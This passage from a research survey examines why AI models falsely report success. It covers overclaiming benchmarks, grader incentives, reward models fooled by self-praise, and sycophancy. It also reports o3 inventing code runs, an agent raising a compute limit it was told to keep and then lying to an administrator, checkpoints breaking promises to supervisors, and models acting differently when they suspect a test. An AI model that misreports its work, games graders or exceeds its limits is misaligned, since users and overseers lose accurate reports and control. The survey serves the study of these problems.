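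The same model thus found many more errors when it had to check claims one at a time. Su and colleagues found something similar when they split writing instructions into separate constraints. But FaithDetector's designers also labelled the claims, so its score partly reflects agreement with their standards. FaithDetector once rejected an agent's claim that an installation had created a certain file, because the agent had not confirmed that the file existed. The designers had accepted the claim, since such installations normally create the file.

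### Scientific requests and three judges

Overclaiming also appears outside software. *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026), from a company that runs AI agents for scientists, tested nine models on the opening requests from 178 real user sessions. Three model judges examined a digest of each transcript and the files the agent produced, and could apply any of 16 fault labels. They applied "overclaiming" most often, in 31.4% of assessments, followed by missing output files, in 22.6%.

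The three judges often disagreed about which runs deserved the label:

| Judges who labelled the run as overclaiming | Share of the 1,602 runs |
|---|---|
| At least one | 54.4% |
| At least two | 26.9% |
| All three | 12.9% |

If each judge had labelled 31.4% of runs at random, at least one judge would have labelled about 68% of runs, and all three would have labelled the same 3%. The judges therefore agreed more than chance predicts, but the share of runs that overclaimed could be 13% if we require all three votes or 54% if we require only one. No person scored any of the runs, so we can't tell which threshold comes closest to an expert's view.

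The overclaiming label in *K-Bench* also covers more than unfinished work. Judges attached it to 92% of the assessments they had marked for misuse of statistics, so it evidently includes conclusions that are too strong for the data. That may be why *K-Bench* and OverclaimBench have such different results for the same model. GPT-5.6-sol had the lowest rate of overclaiming in *K-Bench*, at 6.4%, but in OverclaimBench it misled the user in 95% of its incomplete file reviews.

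GPT-5.6-sol was also one of the three judges, and it scored its own runs more generously than the other judges' scores would predict. But favouritism can't explain its low rate. Even if it had labelled none of its own runs, the other two judges would have labelled about 9.6% of them on average, still far below the overall figure. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the highest rate, at 68.2%. Claude Opus 5 had a rate of 33% despite scoring close to the top overall, so a more capable model does not necessarily report its work more accurately.

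### What developers report

Developers now test their own models for false claims of completion. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to "falsely claim to have completed tasks", but the card's summary gives no rate. The summary also reports that the model is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often follows instructions to assert something it knows to be false when it judges the harm to be low.

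Digital Applied (2026), a firm that analysed Anthropic's card, reports a 4.6% rate of dishonest summaries of coding work for the earlier Claude Fable 5, down from 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In OverclaimBench, however, Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39% of all its runs. The two tests measure different things, and a model may have learned not to describe failing code as a success but still exaggerate how much it read. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding sessions.

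Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, voice this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Smyth and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by writing prompts that resemble ordinary requests. If models overclaim more when they think nobody is checking, the rates in OverclaimBench and in system cards are too low.

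## How training can reward the claim of success

Post-training makes an answer more likely if a grader scores it highly. The grader may be a person, a program, or a reward model, which developers train to score answers as people would. If graders sometimes accept false claims of success, training can make those claims more common. Smyth and colleagues cite this explanation in their study of agents' false reports, but they didn't test it.

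### A grader with three scores

Suppose a model has written an all-s poem that breaks the rule. It can claim success or admit the failure. The grader gives 1 for a claim it accepts, 0 for a false claim it catches, and 0.4 for an admitted failure. These scores are illustrative and don't come from any real system. If the grader catches false claims with probability *q*, a false claim earns on average

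1 × (1 − *q*) + 0 × *q* = 1 − *q*.

An admission always earns 0.4, while a false claim earns 1 − *q* on average, where *q* is the share of false claims the grader catches. The false claim therefore scores better whenever the grader catches fewer than 60% of them. The model doesn't have to calculate this, because training makes false claims more common if they score better than admissions on average.

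Developers can change the result in several ways:

| Grader | False claims caught | Average score of a false claim | Score of an admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30% | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Checks better | 70% | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Gives more credit for admission | 30% | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Takes away 2 points for a caught claim | 30% | 0.1 | 0.4 |

In general, if an admission earns *a* and a caught claim costs *L* points, a false claim pays when

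*q* < (1 − *a*) / (1 + *L*).

The last two changes have drawbacks. If an admission earns 0.8, a successful poem earns only 0.2 more than an admitted failure, so the model has less to gain from trying. A heavy penalty also punishes honest mistakes and may make a model less likely to report real successes. Better checking avoids both problems, and checking a letter rule takes almost no computation.

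Even if the grader catches every failure, training can still lead to false claims when the model can't tell whether its poem passes. Suppose the poem has a 50% chance of passing. Claiming success then scores 0.5 on average, more than the 0.4 for reporting a failure. Training with these scores would favour the claim whenever the poem's chance of passing was above 40%. Preventing false claims would require improving both the grader's checking and the model's checking of its own work.

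When a verifier scores only the text, as in the IFBench paper's training on mechanical rules, the model gets the same reward whether its note falsely claims success or admits failure. The training therefore gives the model no reason to report a failure.

### Answers that praise themselves

The clearest examples of training that rewards claims of success come from projects in which one model graded another's answers. In *SALMON*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) trained an assistant based on Meta's LLaMA-2-70b, using a reward model that scored each answer against written principles, such as conciseness. In early experiments, the assistant began to give general advice instead of solutions, add unnecessary teaching, and praise its own responses, all of which could raise its score without improving its answers. Yang and colleagues report that it appended statements that its answers were helpful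 or perfect.

To measure how easily self-praise misled reward models, Sun and colleagues used pairs of answers in which people had already marked the better one. They then added a fixed passage that began "This response perfectly engages with the instruction" and went on to call the response accurate, safe and detailed. The table shows how often each reward model picked the better answer:

| Reward model | Ordinary pairs | Pairs with self-praise added |
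|---|---|---|
| Trained on preference data, no principles | 71.8% | 56.3% |
| Principles about helpfulness | 72.1% | 17.3% |
| Principles that include a rule against commenting on one's own response | 69.8% | 89.8% |

Guessing would give 50%, so a score of 17.3% means the praise usually made the worse answer win. The researchers must have attached it to the worse answer, or accuracy would have risen. The 89.8% doesn't show that the last reward model understood helpfulness better, because the praise now identified the worse answer. A rule like this works well once someone has noticed the trick. The researchers wrote the praise themselves, so the test measures the reward model's weakness, not how often the assistant exploited it.

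*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports similar behaviour in a simulator, a language model that predicts what a terminal, website or other tool would return to an agent. Nine-tenths of the simulator's reward came from a model judge's scores on five qualities, and the rest came from a rule-based program. The simulator learned to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions, which raised its scores without making its predictions more accurate. An agent trained in such a simulator would receive false reports of success from its tools.

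The developers used three remedies. They based part of the reward on the program's verdict, which wording couldn't affect. They instructed the judge to require an exact match for any output with only one correct value, so praise in those outputs did not increase the reward. They also had the software pass only the predicted output to the judge, without the simulator's reasoning.

Stronger judges are harder to fool. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), models trained against a small judge, Qwen2.5-3B, learned to write very long replies and needlessly reaffirm details of the conversation. The researchers filtered out some of these tricks and added a reward based on length, but the models found others. All the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge not used in training.

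A claim of success usually isn't enough to earn a high reward on its own. Yang and colleagues cite tests on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a model judge compares two answers. Persuasive responses that contained no information about the task won less than 1% of the time. False claims probably earn the most reward when they come with work that looks plausible, such as a poem in which only four words break the rule.

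### Errors that become more convincing

Human graders also make mistakes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models with a standard method based on human preferences, then gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether an answer was correct. The training didn't make the answers more accurate, but it raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted by about 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming problems. Those models are now several generations old, and many graders today are models.

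Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied what happens when a model replaces the human judge. A small Qwen3 model answered school mathematics problems and judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Training then favoured the answers it had accepted. Zhou used an answer key only to measure accuracy. The prompts suppressed reasoning, which kept accuracy low and left many errors to study.

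The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. The share of wrong answers that the judge accepted rose from 65% to 91%, so *q*, the chance of being caught, fell from 35% to 9%. A grader's *q* can therefore change as training favors the errors that the grader misses. A developer who measures *q* only before training may greatly overestimate how often the grader will catch false claims later.

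When Zhou replaced the judge's verdicts with the answer key as the training reward, accuracy rose by 3 points and the judge's pass rate wasn't inflated. The training method was otherwise the same, which shows that the inflation came from rewarding the judge's approval. When three judges from different developers had to agree, they still passed 55% of the wrong answers.

Changing the procedure helped far more. When asked to recompute the solution, the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, but when it had to commit to its own answer before using the candidate's, it accepted 1.2%. For a poem, the equivalent would be to write out each word's first letter before judging whether the poem follows the rule.

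The gap between the pass rate and the true accuracy can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong. When Zhou let the model reason, it answered about 84% of problems correctly, and the gap after training was only about 9 points. A weak grader therefore has fewer errors to reward when strong models do easy tasks, though not when they do tasks they still often fail. The errors were wrong answers to mathematics problems, and Zhou didn't measure what the model said about its own work.

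### What o3 learned about graders

The best-known false claims by a model about its own actions came from OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In April 2025 the research group Transluce reported that a pre-release version had claimed to run code, though it had no way to do so, and had made up details when users questioned it.

OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini describes related behaviour in tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Apollo gave the models a goal and strongly nudged them to pursue it. In one test, an agent had 100 computing credits and was told not to change the limit, but it raised the limit to 500. When a system administrator asked about this, it falsely said it had kept to the original limit. In another test, o3 promised not to use a certain tool and then used it.

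OpenAI later attributed o3's false claims about its actions to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. OpenAI knows its own training better than outsiders do, so the explanation deserves weight. But it would take an experiment to show that different graders would have produced a more honest model.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) come closest to such an experiment in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training) from a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve o3's abilities and included no safety training.

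The researchers trained two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents, such as news articles and papers. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. Each copy then received a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish the job. The table shows how often the copies broke the promise:

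| Checkpoint | Documents about a grader that rewards completion | Documents about a grader that rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The documents changed the late checkpoint's behaviour by 78 points and the early one's by 16. The late checkpoint had broken its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so it behaved as usual when the grader rewarded completion. The pattern was similar in a test where the model could falsify regulatory reports.

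In one transcript, which the researchers chose as an illustration, the model recalled that leadership condemns broken promises. It then reasoned that unit tests would decide its score, made a promise, broke it and didn't tell the user.

A later checkpoint might simply learn more from documents of any kind. To test this, the researchers repeated the method with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. They set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law, and also these three against one another. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's influence grew during training, while the balance among the other three changed comparatively little. The growth varied between tests, and the evidence for it was mixed on some.

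In a separate experiment, the researchers applied the method to a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tests. On one style choice, the documents about the grader shifted the original model's behaviour by 33 points on average and the cheating version's by 86. The same training on Kimi K2.5 increased the shift only from 2 points to 15.

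These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's honesty depend on what it has learned about its grader. But the researchers changed what the model had read about graders, not what its graders had rewarded, so the experiment can't identify which rewards caused the change. The checkpoints also lacked the safety training that a released model receives, and breaking a promise to finish a task differs from writing a false note under a poem.

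### Preference data that favour flattery

Graders can also reward an answer for being pleasant, without mistaking it for a correct one. Developers often train reward models on preference datasets, which contain pairs of answers with the preferred one marked. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that such datasets reward social sycophancy, which it defines as protecting the user's self-image too much. A model can do this by affirming what users want to believe about themselves or by avoiding anything that would challenge those beliefs.

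They measured this behaviour in 11 models, including GPT-5 and GPT-4o. When asked for personal advice, the models offered emotional validation in 72% of responses, compared with 22% of people's responses. The models also accepted the user's framing of the problem in 88% of responses, compared with 60% for people. In another test, the models read the same conflict from each party's point of view and judged whether the writer was in the wrong. In 48% of cases, the models told both parties that they were not in the wrong.

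The preference data show that the incentive exists, but not how much of the models' behaviour it caused. People may also have good reason to rate a validating answer higher, since someone in distress may need comfort more than criticism. Cheng and colleagues tried several remedies with mixed results, and note that users sometimes prefer sycophantic answers.

Flattery is an extreme case of the three-score calculation. No verifier can catch a false claim that a stanza is profound, so *q* is close to zero unless the grader reads attentively. Even a slight preference for praise would then lead training to increase praise. This could help explain the excessive praise that Vennemeyer and colleagues found in moral reasoning, where their formula flagged 67.7% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's responses.

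### Could prediction alone produce the claim?

A model might claim success even if it was never rewarded for doing so. People usually publish a poem after finishing it, so a note about its form normally describes a rule that the poem follows and rarely admits a broken one. A model that learns to predict such text will assign a high probability to a closing note such as "Every word begins with s", whether or not the poem obeys the rule.

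The same could happen when developers fine-tune a model on example conversations, before any grader scores its answers. The example answers are mostly polished and, as Tsui found, rarely include self-corrections. A model can learn from them to end its answers confidently without earning a reward for a false claim.

This account explains the note's wording better than the reward account does, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model already writes at least occasionally. It explains less well why o3's late checkpoint behaved so differently after reading about different graders. Both accounts could be true, since the model could learn the claim through prediction and graders could then make it more frequent or more elaborate.

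An experimenter could separate them by giving the same failed poems to a model after pretraining, after fine-tuning on examples, and after reinforcement learning, and measuring the probability of a false note each time. If each version wrote its own poems, the versions would fail on different texts. If the probability is already high after pretraining, reward isn't needed to explain the claim. If it rises mainly during reinforcement learning, reward is probably responsible for much of it.

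The available comparisons fall short of this. In Højmark and colleagues' study, both the early and late checkpoints had already been through some reinforcement learning. The early one also broke its promise considerably more often before it saw the documents than afterwards, so the behaviour didn't first appear late in training, though it depended more on the grader by then.

Halstead and Westover discuss a case in which o3-mini was asked to check about 2,500 possible factors by hand and pretended to do it. They suspect that OpenAI's safety training contributed, and they propose comparing o1 with o1-preview, which did not go through the reinforcement learning stage of that training. They acknowledge that o1 may also have had more training in other abilities, which would make any difference hard to interpret.

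### Rewarding honest reports

If graders can teach models to make false claims, they should also be able to teach them to report honestly, most directly by rewarding them for admitting failure. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes giving the model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarding it for admitting that it couldn't do them. OpenAI reported that deceptive responses fell from 4.8% for o3 to 2.1% for GPT-5's reasoning model in a sample of conversations typical of real use. The two models differ in many ways, so this training may account for only part of the drop. On OverclaimBench, OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 models still misreported most of their incomplete reviews.

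Anthropic compared methods for making models honest by testing them on models that generate statements they "believe to be false". The best methods were prompts that encourage honesty and fine-tuning on general examples that discourage deception. These methods don't require a grader that can verify each claim, so they are attractive for long tasks where checking takes many resources.

OpenAI researchers tried a more specific method in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025). After GPT-5 Thinking answered, they asked it for a confession that listed the instructions it should have followed, assessed whether the answer had followed each one, and mentioned any uncertainties. A grader scored the confession only for honesty, and this score did not affect the reward for the answer.

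This separation removes a trade-off in the three-score calculation, where generous credit for admitting failure reduced the reward for succeeding. With a separate confession, an honest report of failure can earn the full 1 point, while the failed poem still scores badly. A false report of success earns 1 − *q*, so an honest report earns more whenever the grader has any chance of catching the lie.

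The researchers tested the trained model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour, including breaking instructions and cheating on tests. On average, it misbehaved and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That percentage is of all responses, including those with nothing to confess, so the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed must be higher. The model often confessed when it misbehaved, but the training improved its honesty only modestly, so much of its willingness to confess existed before the training.

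Confessions don't prevent a false claim in the original answer, so users benefit only if the software shows them the confession or acts on it. A model also can't confess a fault it hasn't noticed, such as a bad rhyme. Confessions should work better for agents that skip files, because the transcript records which files they opened.

In later results from Højmark and colleagues, the late o3 checkpoint broke its promise only 9% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded honesty, but it might lie just as readily if it learned that nobody was grading its honesty. A model trained on confessions could have the same weakness. Researchers could test this by training copies of the model on documents that describe confessions as ungraded, then checking whether the copies still confess.
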